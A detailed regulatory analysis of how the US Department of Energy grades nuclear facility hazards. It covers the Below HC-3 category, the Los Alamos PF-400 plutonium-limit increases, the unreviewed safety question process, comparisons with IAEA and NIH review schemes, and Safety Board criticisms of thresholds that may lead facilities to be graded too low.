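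The field office seems to have been right. *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 24, 2023* (Boussouf and Gutowski, 2023) describes Triad's own assessment of what appears to be the same campaign. The assessment team found five problems to fix before the campaign started, including hazards that needed more analysis.

A review can also be unnecessary. In 2026 the field office asked for an exemption from the readiness order so that Los Alamos could install a new trailer for X-raying waste containers. According to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 27, 2026* (2026), a senior NNSA official agreed with the reasoning but said no exemption was needed. The trailer would not substantially change the safety basis, equipment, procedures, training or staffing.

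### What remains Below HC-3

Part 830's quality assurance rules still apply Below HC-3. Contractors must follow approved procedures, calibrate their monitoring equipment and have someone other than the designer check each design. DOE's contracts also require them to identify and evaluate the hazards of their work, but they can usually start work without a formal readiness review. DNFSB described a case at Los Alamos in which a cleanup contractor concluded that sampling inside a building needed no such review because the work was Below HC-3.

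"Below HC-3" refers only to the radiological hazard. A building with almost no radioactive material could still hold enough toxic gas to injure people off the site. EFCOG therefore recommends a second set of grades for these buildings, based on unmitigated harm from chemicals, explosives, lasers and other nonradiological hazards:

- **Low hazard:** significant harm could occur only within about 100 meters. The contractor writes a hazard analysis and revalidates it every five years.
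- **Moderate hazard:** significant harm could occur elsewhere on the site. The contractor writes a safety assessment, which can resemble a documented safety analysis, and revises it annually.
- **High hazard:** significant harm could reach the public. The contractor writes the same kind of assessment, and the local DOE office approves it unless it has delegated that authority.

A building's worst hazard determines its grade. A building with radioactive material in the Below HC-3 category is at least low-hazard, and EFCOG recommends analyzing it in more detail than an ordinary low-hazard operation. It also recommends a readiness check before startup and a process for reviewing changes, modeled on the unreviewed safety question process.

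EFCOG's approach is looser than DOE's about which controls can lower a building's hazard class. DOE's method for nuclear facilities credits only one control, the inventory limit. EFCOG also tells analysts not to credit active safety systems, but it allows "initial conditions," which may include administrative controls and active equipment, to keep a building in a lower class. A contractor could therefore grade a building as low hazard partly by assuming that a fan will work. EFCOG asks contractors to document such assumptions and protect them with regular checks, and it suggests telling the local DOE office.

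### A building that changed category

The Radiological Laboratory/Utility/Office Building at Los Alamos shows what a change of category involves. Chemists there analyze small samples of plutonium, for example to check whether metal is good enough for a weapon component. They had long done this work in a 1950s building where DOE now restricts operations for safety reasons. DOE planned to replace that building with a laboratory and office building and a separate HC-2 nuclear facility. It completed the laboratory building in 2011 but later canceled the nuclear facility, so the new laboratories had to take on work that DOE had not designed them to do alone.

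#### From 8.4 to 38.6 grams

The building opened as a Below HC-3 facility with a limit of 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 equivalent. A material's plutonium-239 equivalent is the amount of plutonium-239 that would give the same dose if someone inhaled it.

In 2014 NNSA issued guidance on using newer dose data and release fractions to set the thresholds. According to DOE's *Final Environmental Assessment of Proposed Changes for Analytical Chemistry and Materials Characterization* (2018), this raised the HC-3 threshold for plutonium-239 to 38.6 grams, so the building could hold more than four times as much as before. DOE reasoned that the acceptable risk had not changed, because under the new assumptions 38.6 grams posed the same health risk it had previously calculated for 8.4 grams.

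The building stayed Below HC-3, so this increase did not trigger a documented safety analysis, technical safety requirements or the readiness reviews that came with the later upgrade. NNSA studied the environmental effects of the larger quantity in 2015 and concluded that no further environmental review was needed. The old limit was stricter than necessary if the new assumptions are right, but if they are wrong, the building gained plutonium without the detailed examination that an HC-3 facility gets.

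#### From 38.6 to 400 grams

The higher limit was still too low for the work that DOE wanted to do there. In 2018 DOE proposed moving the building to HC-3 with a limit of 400 grams, about 15 percent of the 2,610 grams that it then allowed in the category. It gave three main reasons for choosing 400:

- Even an unmitigated accident should not give a member of the public more than 1 rem, or a worker elsewhere on the site more than 5 rem. The ventilation and other equipment would not need to be safety class or safety significant.
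- The plutonium would stay within a lower security category, so the building would not need the elaborate perimeter defenses of the Plutonium Facility next door.
- The limit was below the roughly 450 grams at which a plutonium criticality becomes possible, so the building would not need criticality alarms.

The assessment also lists a documented safety analysis among the requirements that would apply only if the limit were above 400 grams. This appears to conflict with Part 830, which requires such an analysis for every HC-3 facility. DOE may have meant a longer analysis that relied on the building's safety equipment.

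Los Alamos had to produce a new safety basis. Lunn (2023), in *TA-55 building entrusted with more plutonium capability*, reports that staff wrote or revised nearly 200 procedures over a year and a half, and that the facility more than doubled its operations staff. The facility's operations manager called the greater formality the biggest challenge. Staff had to create documents from scratch, introduce new training and prove to DOE that they could work safely.

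In 2021, according to DNFSB, Triad checked that it had put the new safety basis into practice and began assessing its own readiness. A contractor team completed the operational readiness review in February 2022. *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending March 4, 2022* (Gutowski and Plaue, 2022) reports that the team made four pre-start findings and three post-start findings. One pre-start finding was that Triad had not identified all the maintenance the building needed.

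One post-start finding was that the safety basis assumed a quantity of "material at risk" (material that an accident could release), but no control protected that assumption. An HC-3 facility depends heavily on its inventory limit, so it is surprising that the fix could wait until after startup. However, Gutowski and Plaue do not specify the assumption, and it may have been minor.

The federal review followed in May, about a month later than the Safety Board had projected in 2021 (ExchangeMonitor, *Fed review of RLUOB recategorization in May*, 2022). *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending May 13, 2022* (Boussouf, Gutowski and Plaue, 2022) states that the federal team made eight findings about Triad. Triad's maintenance program did not meet the requirements for HC-3, and parts of its fire protection program were not yet effective. Triad was supposed to have corrected the problems from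 its own review by then, so the repeated concern about maintenance suggests the second review was worth doing.

The team also made two findings about NNSA's field office, which had no basic plan for overseeing the building and too few qualified staff to support the change. A higher category gives the regulator more work too.

In July 2022, Triad sent the field office its plan for correcting the problems (Boussouf and Gutowski, 2022, *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending July 15, 2022*). A team from the Los Alamos and Sandia field offices later checked the corrections required before startup. On February 7, 2023, nine months after the federal review, NNSA authorized the building to operate as an HC-3 facility under the name PF-400.

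#### A permission and a limit

The upgrade increased the amount of work in the building but did not change the kind, as one Los Alamos director told Lunn. Until then, much of the laboratory space had stood idle because the building's low category did not allow it to hold enough plutonium to use the space. To get permission to do more, Los Alamos had to show that its staff, procedures and equipment were ready.

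By contrast, DOE chose the 400-gram figure largely because it was about as much as the building could hold without stricter security, criticality alarms and designated safety equipment. The category allowed far more, and the danger does not suddenly increase at 400 grams. Choosing a limit this way is reasonable when planning a building, since staying below the thresholds for those requirements does keep the hazard small. But an organization that needs more material then has a reason to revisit the limit whenever it finds a way to meet or avoid the next set of requirements.

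On February 20, 2026, Triad submitted a revised safety basis that raised the limit to the maximum for HC-3, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 27, 2026* (2026). The inspectors gave no figure for the maximum, which was 2,610 grams in the 2018 assessment but is about 1,090 grams under the thresholds in DOE's current standard. Both are well above 450 grams, so the building can stay in HC-3 only if Triad can show that the nature of the work rules out a criticality. Triad made that argument in the revision and added a criticality safety program.

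The field office approved the revision without conditions on March 25, less than five weeks later. It commented that the safety basis should better document the review behind the criticality argument, but left this for the next annual update, which DOE no longer routinely approves. That was generous, because the building's category depends on that argument.

PF-400 remains an HC-3 facility after the approval. The inspectors' short reports on the change give no date for when it would start using the higher limit and mention no new readiness review. In 2018 DOE expected a limit above 400 grams to bring much stricter security and probably designated safety equipment, but the reports do not cover either.

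The HC-2 Plutonium Facility next door gets more attention. In early 2026 the field office approved its revised safety basis with conditions, most of them about fire protection (DNFSB, 2026). DOE's independent assessors also spent part of 2025 examining how Los Alamos manages that facility's safety systems. Their report, *Independent Assessment of Safety System Management at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026), was part of a series on selected HC-1 and HC-2 facilities. PF-400's category keeps it out of that series, however close it comes to the HC-2 threshold.

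Day-to-day federal oversight of PF-400 therefore depends mostly on the local field office, which is still understaffed. In late May 2026 it had about 75 percent of its planned staff and expected to lose several more people within months, many of them in safety oversight, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). The staffing plan was also out of date because it did not account for the increasing pace of work at the site.

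## Judging experiments and changes the analysis did not foresee

Laboratories keep changing after DOE has approved their safety analyses. Chemists try new reactions, engineers replace pumps, and staff sometimes find that the building doesn't match its drawings. At a facility in Hazard Category 1, 2 or 3, the contractor uses the unreviewed safety question process to determine whether it can proceed on its own authority or needs DOE's approval first. Contractors are not allowed to grade this process, so they must answer the same questions for a tiny experiment as for a large one.

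### What starts the process

Section 830.203, as the Department of Energy amended it in 2020, lists four triggers:

- a temporary or permanent change to the facility that the analysis describes;
- a temporary or permanent change to the procedures that it describes;
- a test or experiment that it does not describe;
- a possible inadequacy in the analysis itself.

DOE reads "changes" and "tests and experiments" broadly. A crane standing beside a building for a week can count as a change, because it could fall on the building in a way the safety analysis did not cover. "Tests and experiments" covers any new activity that the safety basis leaves out. Maintenance does not count as a change if it only restores equipment to its original design. But plugging some of a heat exchanger's tubes during maintenance is a change, because it reduces the exchanger's capacity.

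According to the Department of Energy's 2022 guide, a finding that DOE must approve a change means that DOE has not yet accepted the risk. It doesn't mean that the change is dangerous, because the contractor checks separately that the change is safe.

The contractor may start with a screening, where a trained employee compares the proposal with the text of the analysis. If none of the first three triggers applies, the employee records why and the review ends. The contractor can also skip the review for kinds of change that DOE has agreed to exclude, such as those confined to office areas. Every other proposal gets a full "determination". A second qualified person who had no part in preparing the proposal checks both screenings and determinations. This person may work in the same department.

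Mistakes in screening are hard to catch later. The contractor sends DOE a summary of its determinations every year, but it can leave out changes it screened out or excluded.

### The six questions

In a determination, the reviewer asks whether the change could:

1. make an accident in the existing analysis more likely;
2. make the consequences of such an accident worse;
3. make equipment important to safety more likely to malfunction in a way that the analysis covers;
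4. make the consequences of such a malfunction worse;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a different type of malfunction in that equipment.

A single yes means that the change involves an unreviewed safety question and needs DOE's approval.

DOE counts an increase in likelihood or consequences only if it is "discernible". Most analyses sort accidents into broad bins, such as "unlikely" and "extremely unlikely", and a move from one bin to the next is discernible. An increase within a bin can also count if it is obvious, for example if a safety interlock will have to work in harsher conditions than its design allows. Replacing the interlock with a newer model does not require a new calculation of how often it might fail.

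No comparable tolerance applies to new types of accident. The reviewer lists the types in the existing analysis and compares them with the plausible types that the change could create. If the change makes a previously implausible accident plausible, the answer is yes, however unlikely the accident still is. Replacing a mechanical control system with a digital one could lead to a yes on the question about malfunctions, because software can fail in ways that mechanical parts cannot. However, an accident missing from the analysis is not necessarily new, because analysts leave out some accidents that are already covered by a similar and worse one with the same controls.

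### The test DOE dropped in 2020

The "margin of safety" test that DOE removed in 2020 was adapted from one that the NRC added to its own rule in 1968. The NRC's version referred to margins defined in the basis for a plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits in its license. DOE wrote only that "a margin of safety could be reduced", so contractors had to decide what a margin was.

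In a 2018 Federal Register proposal, DOE gave its reasons for removing the test. Periodic surveys of determinations indicated that the test added nothing to the others, and people in the field complained that it was subjective and took up safety staff's time. The NRC had removed the phrase from its own rule in 1999 after similar problems.

Commenters objected that the NRC had added other criteria when it did so. DOE replied that the NRC applies those criteria only to large reactors, not to other nuclear facilities. This answer is fair for most of DOE's buildings but weaker for its reactors, which Part 830 also covers.

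If the surveys were right, DOE lost little by dropping the test. Gradual drift is a harder problem, because each properly approved change becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Ten changes, each too small to discern, could add up to a significant one. The danger is smaller where the analysis gives actual doses, because the contractor has a figure to compare against. In 2020 DOE said it would consider more guidance on cumulative changes. Under its 2022 guide, engineers should consider cumulative effects when equipment is already degraded, but the guide has no similar check for a series of approved changes.

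### One experiment, two answers

A hypothetical HC-3 laboratory holds up to 100 grams of plutonium-239. Its safety analysis covers dissolving up to 5 grams at a time in nitric acid inside a glovebox. The analysis includes two accidents, a spill and a fire, and only one glovebox failure, a torn glove.

The chemists want to measure how fast a new plutonium alloy dissolves. In the first version of the experiment, they dissolve 4 grams in acid of a strength that the analysis already covers. In the second, they dissolve only 0.1 gram but then recover the plutonium by passing the solution through a column of ion-exchange resin, small plastic beads that hold on to plutonium. The analysis doesn't mention resin. Resin can react violently with strong nitric acid, especially if the resin gets hot or dries out, and gas from the reaction can burst the column.

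The analysis describes neither version, so both need a determination.

| Could the experiment... | 4 grams, acid only | 0.1 gram, with resin |
|---|---|---|
| make a spill or fire more likely? | No, the handling is the same | No, the analysis already assumes more combustible material than this |
| make a spill or fire worse? | No, 4 grams is less than 5 | No, 0.1 gram is far less than 5 |
| make a torn glove more likely? | No | No |
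| make a torn glove more harmful? | No | No, there is less plutonium to escape |
| create a different type of accident? | No | **Yes, the column could burst** |
| create a different type of equipment failure? | No | **Yes, fragments could break the glovebox window** |

The contractor can approve the 4-gram experiment itself. The 0.1-gram experiment needs DOE's approval, although it uses a fortieth of the plutonium.

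The chemists might fit the column with a pressure relief valve. If the safety analysis would have to credit the valve as safety-significant equipment, the answer is still yes. Under the guide, the need for such a control is a sign that the change creates or worsens an accident, and DOE has to judge whether the control is good enough. Otherwise a contractor could avoid outside review by adding safety equipment.

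### Why novelty matters even when the quantity is small

There is reason to send an experiment with one-tenth of a gram to a federal agency, even though that is about a four-hundredth of the amount that would put a building into HC-3. Hazard categories and dose estimates both rest on assumptions about how material could escape, so the old estimates do not cover an experiment that introduces another way. A contractor that calls the new hazard small is relying on an analysis that left it out.

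Small amounts can also be harmful at close range. A tenth of a gram of plutonium-239 undergoes about 230 million decays per second. Suppose the column bursts and the chemist at the glovebox inhales one part in 100,000, or about 2,300 becquerels. At roughly 0.00005 sieverts per becquerel, the value for workers, the dose is about 0.11 sieverts, or 11 rem. DOE's normal limit for a radiation worker is 5 rem a year. The hazard category would not reflect this danger, because DOE calculated the thresholds for people outside the building. The six questions cover it because they apply to workers inside the facility as well as to the public and the environment.

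The process still depends on somebody thinking of the new accident. A reviewer who did not know that resin reacts with nitric acid would answer no to all six questions. Reviewers also assume that people will follow the written procedure, so they consider whether a chemical in it could react in a new way, but not whether someone might add the wrong chemical by mistake.

DOE's guide acknowledges that reviewing every change could stifle researchers' creativity. This is most awkward where one contractor runs a building and another does experiments in it. The guide suggests that the visiting group write a hazard analysis of its own work that fits within the analysis for the building. The group then checks each new idea against its own analysis before taking the change through the formal process with the building's operator. This division of labor seems sensible, because visiting chemists, for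 example, are more likely to know about a resin they use, while the operator is more likely to know what a broken glovebox would do to the rest of the building.

### What may go on in the meantime

The 4-gram experiment can start once the contractor completes its review. The resin experiment must wait until DOE approves it and any changes to the safety analysis. The rest of the laboratory continues to operate under the existing safety basis.

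It is different if the hazard is already there. Suppose an inspector finds that the chemists installed the resin column last month without telling anyone. The analysis no longer matches the laboratory, so it may be inadequate. Section 830.203, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unreviewed safety question process*, then requires the contractor to:

1. put the facility in a safe condition, for example by stopping work in that glovebox;
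2. notify DOE;
3. carry out a determination and promptly tell DOE the result;
4. send DOE an evaluation of the situation's safety before lifting any restrictions.

To make the determination, the contractor can answer the six questions as if the column were still a proposal. If every answer is no, the contractor could have approved the column on its own, and it can lift the restrictions after submitting the evaluation. If any answer is yes, DOE has to approve how the contractor proceeds.

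The rule sets no deadlines in days, but the guide recommends some. The contractor should confirm within seven days that the analysis may be inadequate, and complete the determination within another seven. If the result is yes, the evaluation should follow within 30 days, unless the facility is in a shutdown state where the problem poses no hazard. When a fix will take longer than about a month and there is a strong need to keep operating, the contractor can ask DOE for a "justification for continued operation", a temporary approval with extra controls that should last no more than a year. A contractor cannot use it to start a planned activity, so it does not become a faster route for new experiments.

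New methods of analysis are an exception. If a periodic review shows that a site needs to use newer earthquake data, for example, the contractor does not have to declare a possible inadequacy at once. It can first finish the new analysis and compare the results with the building's design. Without this exception, every scientific advance could shut down facilities. The drawback is that a facility might operate for a long time on an analysis that its engineers are already replacing.

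### Grading experiments at research reactors

DOE's process sorts changes into two groups according to who must approve them. The IAEA's *Safety in the Utilization and Modification of Research Reactors* (2022) recommends a finer scale for research reactors, in which the operator places each experiment or modification in one of four categories before it goes ahead.

| Effect on safety | What belongs there | Who reviews it |
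|---|---|---|
| Major | Work that could impair safety equipment, goes beyond the license or approved analysis, or could introduce hazards that nobody has addressed | The reactor manager, a safety committee and the regulator, under the same procedures as for the reactor itself |
| Significant | Work within the license and analysis that requires new operating limits or procedures, or could significantly reduce the margin to a criticality | The reactor manager and safety committee, then the regulator as national rules require |
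| Minor | Work within all existing limits, with significant safety margins and no new procedures | The reactor manager, with periodic checks by the committee |
| None | Work that presents no hazard | The reactor manager, with periodic checks by the committee |

An unaddressed hazard goes into the top category, even if it may prove trivial. Experimenters who think it is harmless have to show that to the committee and the regulator. This is stricter than DOE's process in one respect, because the new experiment must follow the same design and construction procedures as the reactor and also get outside approval.

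Repeated experiments need less review. An earlier safety analysis can cover an experiment with only minor changes if those changes do not affect the analysis. The IAEA also treats the production of radioactive isotopes as a repeat if the target material behaves the same way physically and chemically, and the operator irradiates it in the same equipment within the approved neutron flux. The safety committee should periodically review the minor cases, partly because aging equipment can move an experiment into a higher category even when no one has changed the experiment.

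The project manager proposes the category, so the scheme has the same weakness as DOE's. An experiment with an unaddressed hazard reaches the regulator only if someone notices the hazard. The IAEA partly compensates by asking operators to allow for design errors and faulty installation when they choose a category. It also recommends that the regulator approve the sorting procedure.

### Grading genetic experiments by type

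The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) take another approach in the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules, which apply to institutions that receive NIH funding for such research. In their April 2024 edition, the guidelines set the route for review mainly by the type of experiment:

- The NIH director must approve the deliberate transfer of drug resistance to a microbe that is not known to acquire it naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control.
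- NIH staff and the institution's biosafety committee must approve the cloning of genes for extremely potent toxins.
- The committee alone must approve most work with disease-causing organisms before it begins.
- For many lower-risk experiments, researchers need only notify the committee when they start.
- Some experiments are exempt.

A researcher can usually find the right route without predicting the result, because the organism, the gene and the procedure are known from the start.

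The guidelines treat unknown hazards in two different ways. If researchers put DNA from one of the most dangerous viruses, such as Ebola, into a harmless bacterium, they may work at the second of four biosafety levels once they have shown that the DNA is only an irreversibly defective part of the virus's genome. Without that proof, they must use the highest level. But if an experiment appears nowhere on the lists, by default researchers need only notify the committee when they start, and the committee reviews the experiment after it has begun.

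This default is reasonable as long as the lists include the dangerous types of work, since much of what remains involves harmless organisms. But it relies on NIH to keep up with new techniques. In 2024, for example, NIH added explicit requirements for gene drives, which can spread a gene through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance. Under the IAEA's approach, a new technique with an unaddressed hazard would go to the top category even if no one had updated a list. For research that often produces surprises, the IAEA's default seems safer, though it would send more harmless experiments to regulators.

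### The gap Below HC-3

The unreviewed safety question process does not apply to facilities Below HC-3. For facilities downgraded to that level, the Department of Energy's 2018 categorization standard recommends instead checking that the category still holds whenever a change or new information affects the assumptions behind it. DOE's examples include extra material, a new energy source, new sample results, unexpected material found while dismantling a building, and drier conditions than the analyst assumed. A change to the features that keep parts of the facility independent could also affect the category, as could a change that undermines the argument against a criticality.

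DOE does not expressly extend this check to facilities that the initial screening classified as Below HC-3. The main safeguard at those facilities is the control on inventory.

The check is also narrower than the six questions, because it covers only whether the category is still right. Suppose the chemists took their resin column to a laboratory Below HC-3. The 0.1 gram of plutonium would add less than 0.003 to the sum of ratios. If the laboratory had qualified through the initial screening, its category would not depend on the material's form or on energy sources, so the column would not affect it. If the laboratory had qualified through a downgrade, the contractor should consider the column as a new energy source, but would probably find that the category still held. Part 830 would not require the contractor to ask DOE about the new type of accident in either case. The chemists would have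 to rely on the hazard review that DOE's contracts require for all work, or on a voluntary change process like the one EFCOG recommends.

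## How hazardous work comes to be graded too low

A contractor whose facility is classified as Below HC-3 does not have to write a documented safety analysis or put changes through the unreviewed safety question process. If the facility belongs in a higher category, those are the checks most likely to reveal the mistake. Under-classification, giving work a lower grade than its hazard warrants, can therefore last a long time.

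Nobody knows how often hazardous work is graded too low. The known cases show how the errors arise, but they can't be used to estimate a rate, because most came to light when workers took new measurements or somebody got hurt. A wrongly graded building where neither has happened looks just like a correctly graded one.

### Three rulebooks for one category

Part 830 requires contractors to categorize a facility "consistent with" the 1992 edition of DOE's categorization standard. DOE interprets this as allowing other documents if the method is fundamentally the same. By 2020 it accepted the 1992 edition, the 2018 edition, and a directive that NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons arm, issued in 2011 and revised in 2014. Contractors could use the NNSA directive only for the final categorization.

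The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board objected to this arrangement. In February 2020, in Recommendation 2020-1, it asked DOE to amend Part 830 to require every contractor to use the same version. Its staff then compared the three documents, and Summers (2021) sent their report to the Secretary of Energy in January 2021. The covering letter called the NNSA directive technically unjustified and "not conservative", meaning it did not err on the side of caution. The letter advised DOE to stop using the directive, correct the 2018 edition, and check whether the newer methods had already put facilities in the wrong category.

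### Favorable assumptions

The staff compared the HC-2 thresholds for four common materials. A higher threshold lets a facility hold more material while staying in HC-3, where DOE accepts a simplified safety analysis.

| Material | 2018 standard (Ci) | NNSA directive (Ci) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 258,000 | 781,000 | 203% |
| Uranium-235 | 954 | 2,620 | 175% |
| Plutonium-238 | 73.7 | 176 | 139% |
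| Plutonium-239 | 67.6 | 162 | 140% |

The gap comes from different assumptions about how fast the body absorbs material from the lungs. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) sorts inhaled materials into fast (F), moderate (M) and slow (S) absorption classes, each with its own dose coefficient. For the HC-2 thresholds, both editions of DOE's standard use whichever class gives the highest dose. NNSA used the ICRP's default class, which the ICRP recommends when "no specific information is available".

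For plutonium-239 this choice accounts for the whole difference. The 2018 threshold uses a coefficient of 0.00012 sieverts per becquerel, the value for class F. The default is class M, with a coefficient of 0.00005. Nothing else in the threshold formula changes, and the threshold is inversely proportional to the coefficient:

67.6 Ci × (0.00012 ÷ 0.00005) = 162 Ci

The HC-2 threshold for plutonium-239 is 1.09 kilograms under the 2018 standard and 2.61 kilograms under the directive. If a building holds two kilograms and the contractor has ruled out a criticality, it is HC-2 under the standard but HC-3 under the directive.

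Whether the higher figure is unsafe depends on what the building contains. Because plutonium oxide dissolves very slowly in the lungs, its dose coefficient is below even the default, and 162 curies would still be a cautious threshold for a building that held only oxide. Uranium compounds, by contrast, give the highest dose when they dissolve slowly. The ICRP's default for uranium is class M, but several DOE facilities hold uranium dioxide, which is class S, and the default understates its dose by a factor of nearly three. The staff argued that DOE knows what its facilities hold, so it has no reason to use a default meant for people who lack that information.

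The uranium-235 figures probably matter less than the percentage suggests. Uranium-235 reaches 954 curies only at about 440 metric tons, and a facility that cannot rule out a criticality is classified as HC-2 at a far smaller quantity.

DOE officials told the staff that contractors could adjust the directive's thresholds during the final categorization. The staff answered that the guidance covered adjustments for the release fraction but not for the absorption class, so nobody had to check whether the default class suited the material. In May 2021 NNSA added text that allows the default class where the form of the material justifies it. This seems to resolve the objection for new categorizations, but not for old ones.

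In a reply to the Safety Board, the Department of Energy (2023) stated that there was no evidence that any facility "has been or could be" under-categorized through the defaults. This may be right about "has been", but "could be" is hard to accept, because uranium dioxide is a clear example of a material for which the default is not cautious.

The HC-3 thresholds also changed, apparently by accident. In 1992 DOE took the EPA's table of values and multiplied each by 20. The EPA had capped the dose at 0.5 rem for the whole body or 5 rem for any single organ, whichever was reached first. DOE's thresholds therefore had caps of 10 rem for the whole body and 100 rem for any organ, but the text of the 1992 standard mentioned only the 10 rem. When NNSA and DOE later recalculated the thresholds, they followed the text and so dropped the organ limit.

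Dropping the organ limit matters for plutonium because it collects in bone. A person who inhales it reaches 100 rem to the bone before reaching 10 rem to the whole body. The HC-3 threshold for plutonium-239 has risen from 8.4 grams to about 38 grams. Newer dose data and release fractions explain some of the increase, but the staff did not work out how much came from dropping the organ limit. DOE agreed that the 1992 text was incorrect and that the methods differed, but said it had seen no evidence that the new thresholds were less conservative.

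An analyst could have found the missing limit by recalculating the 1992 plutonium threshold from the 1992 text, because the result would not have matched the table. The lung assumption becomes apparent when a contractor switches from one document to the other and its building changes category. Before adopting new thresholds, DOE can address both problems by running the old and new methods on the same inventories and listing every facility whose category depends on the choice.

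### Exclusions that nobody tests

Under the 2018 standard, whether excluded sealed sources and Type B packages would survive the accidents possible in a particular facility is not tested until the final categorization. A facility that screens as Below HC-3 skips that step. A contractor can therefore avoid the test by excluding sources, if leaving them out brings the facility below HC-3.

A building might hold 3,000 curies of cobalt-60 in sealed sources, with a large store of solvent in the next room. The HC-3 threshold for cobalt-60 is 290 curies, so the sum of ratios is about 10 if the sources are counted and zero if they are excluded. The federal transport test for "special form" sources includes ten minutes at 800 °C, and a solvent fire could last much longer. Under the standard, the contractor "should" not exclude the sources if the building has hazards that the sources were not designed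 for, but this is only advice. The contractor might learn about the fire hazard only from an analysis that isn't required.

DOE is stricter with facilities that need a documented safety analysis. Under its main standard for those analyses, the analyst must acknowledge any Type B packages and may leave them out of the analysis of an accident only after showing that they would survive it. Summers notes that facilities Below HC-3 typically do not use that standard.

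The staff found similar gaps in two other exclusions. One smoke detector contains a trivial amount of radioactive material, but the standard does not warn contractors against excluding smoke detectors at a facility that routinely accumulates them. The standard also lets a contractor rule out a criticality by a "simple screening" of the nature of the process, but it does not define the nature of the process or give criteria for the screening. A contractor could use a weak argument in that screening to take a facility with a kilogram of plutonium-239, more than twice the criticality limit, out of HC-2.

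A large gap between what a building holds and what its contractor counted is an obvious warning sign, but contractors would have to report both totals to make it easy to see. The staff suggested counting sealed sources and packages at the initial screening, then letting contractors exclude them from the final categorization if they can show that the containers would survive. This would stop unsupported exclusions, but it would also require a hazard analysis for some buildings that hold only a few well-protected sources. It might be enough to have contractors test an exclusion only when counting the excluded material would change the facility's category.

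### Adjustments that only go down

The 1992 standard explains how a contractor can move a building from HC-2 to a lower category if its material would escape less easily than the thresholds assume. It has no equivalent passage for material that would escape more easily. The 2018 edition adds one, but only as advice, and gives no examples of when to apply it. The advice also does not apply to facilities that screened as Below HC-3.

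For example, one building might have a sum of ratios of 1.2 but hold material that would escape only half as easily as the threshold assumes. Another might have a sum of 0.8 but hold material that would escape twice as easily. With the right release fractions, the sums are 0.6 and 1.6, so the buildings should swap categories. In practice, the first contractor asks for a downgrade to Below HC-3, the second contractor does nothing, and both buildings end up Below HC-3.

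Cost is also an incentive to grade hazardous work too low. A contractor has good reason to pay for an analysis that could spare it from writing a safety basis, but no such reason to pay for an analysis that could require one.

The staff listed ten places where the 2018 standard uses "should" and ought to use "shall". These include recommendations to use controls to keep a facility Below HC-3, to maintain the assumptions behind a facility's category, and to use upper estimates of how much material would become airborne. DOE replied that it had not identified any "should" that had caused or would cause under-classification, though it agreed that the wording needed a review. It also said that staying consistent with the 1992 edition had meant keeping the same split between requirements and guidance. DOE thus treated higher thresholds as consistent with the 1992 edition, but saw consistency as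 a reason not to make the wording firmer.

If every adjustment at a site over several years has lowered a hazard category, either the site's buildings are unusually safe or nobody has checked for categories that were set too low. DOE could correct this bias by requiring upward adjustments on the same terms as downward ones, including at facilities that were only screened.

### New information with no process to receive it

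Workers can also discover something unexpected that shows a facility's hazard category is no longer correct or never was. The unreviewed safety question process covers such discoveries at HC-2 and HC-3 facilities, but it was unclear what contractors should do at facilities categorized as Below HC-3.

The Liquid Effluent Retention Facility at DOE's Hanford site in Washington State stores contaminated liquid in three large basins. It was categorized as Below HC-3 based on an analysis that assumed all the radioactive material was in liquid form. In 2019, workers preparing to replace the cover of one basin found sludge. Caleca and Fox (2019) report in *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending July 19, 2019* that the contractor's review committee concluded the category might be wrong. The committee declared a potential inadequacy, even though the rule did not require it for this facility, and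 kept modified operating restrictions in place.

The new analysis took until March 2020. According to *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending March 20, 2020* (Caleca and Fox, 2020), the facility's maximum permitted inventory exceeded the HC-3 thresholds at the initial screening. The contractor then adjusted the thresholds to account for the release fraction of a credible worst-case accident, and the facility stayed Below HC-3. The contractor submitted this result to DOE for approval. The sludge therefore invalidated the original reasoning but did not prove that the category was too low.

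N3B, the contractor cleaning up older parts of the Los Alamos site, was responsible for a former radioactive liquid waste facility called TA-21-257 and some disused waste pipes beside it. Both were graded below Hazard Category 3 (HC-3). In 2020, measurements showed more radioactive material than N3B expected, but its unreviewed safety question procedure covered only HC-2 and HC-3 facilities. Plaue and Gutowski (2020) reported in *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending July 10, 2020* that N3B asked DOE on July 7 for a variance so that it could use the procedure anyway.

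DOE approved the variance about a month later, and N3B declared a potential inadequacy the next day. Plaue and Gutowski (2020), in *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending August 14, 2020*, add that N3B recalculated the category, concluded that the facility and pipes held HC-3 quantities, and paused work there. N3B spent a month getting permission to start the process at TA-21-257, whereas DOE's guide would have recommended confirming the problem within seven days if the facility had already been HC-3.

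The Safety Board's staff said that unclear guidance had delayed both cases. In both, the warning sign was a measurement that contradicted an assumption behind the category. Old waste facilities seem especially prone to this, because a contractor may have to rely on decades-old records until somebody takes samples. The simplest remedy is to give every facility Below HC-3 a written rule for such discoveries. It could require the contractor to stop the affected work, inform DOE and recalculate the category by a set date.

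### What DOE agreed to change

The Safety Board revised and reaffirmed Recommendation 2020-1 in June 2021, and the Secretary of Energy accepted it that September. The Department of Energy (DOE) issued its plan for carrying it out in June 2022. In March 2023, DOE sent the Safety Board an analysis of its options, which recommended replacing the three documents with one updated standard and making it part of Part 830.

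The analysis also found a legal problem dating from 2001. A federal agency can make a separate document part of a rule by citing it, but only with approval from the Director of the Federal Register. DOE had not obtained that approval for the 1992 standard, and approval would have covered only that edition, not the two later documents. The phrase "consistent with" was therefore being treated as more binding than DOE had formally made it.

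DOE may also have trouble getting the new standard approved, because the Director presumes that an agency's own publications are unsuitable for citing in this way. DOE considered printing the standard in an appendix to the rule, which would not need the Director's approval, but noted that this approach was less familiar within the department and might meet more resistance there.

The new standard would not require existing facilities to update their categories unless they significantly changed the material at risk or met other criteria that DOE had not yet chosen. This spares contractors a lot of paperwork, but a building wrongly categorized as Below HC-3 could keep that category indefinitely. DOE also planned a separate evaluation of how existing facilities had used the older methods, which probably matters more for safety than the new standard. It also intended to consider requiring contractors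 to keep their calculations up to date at some facilities close to the HC-3 threshold.

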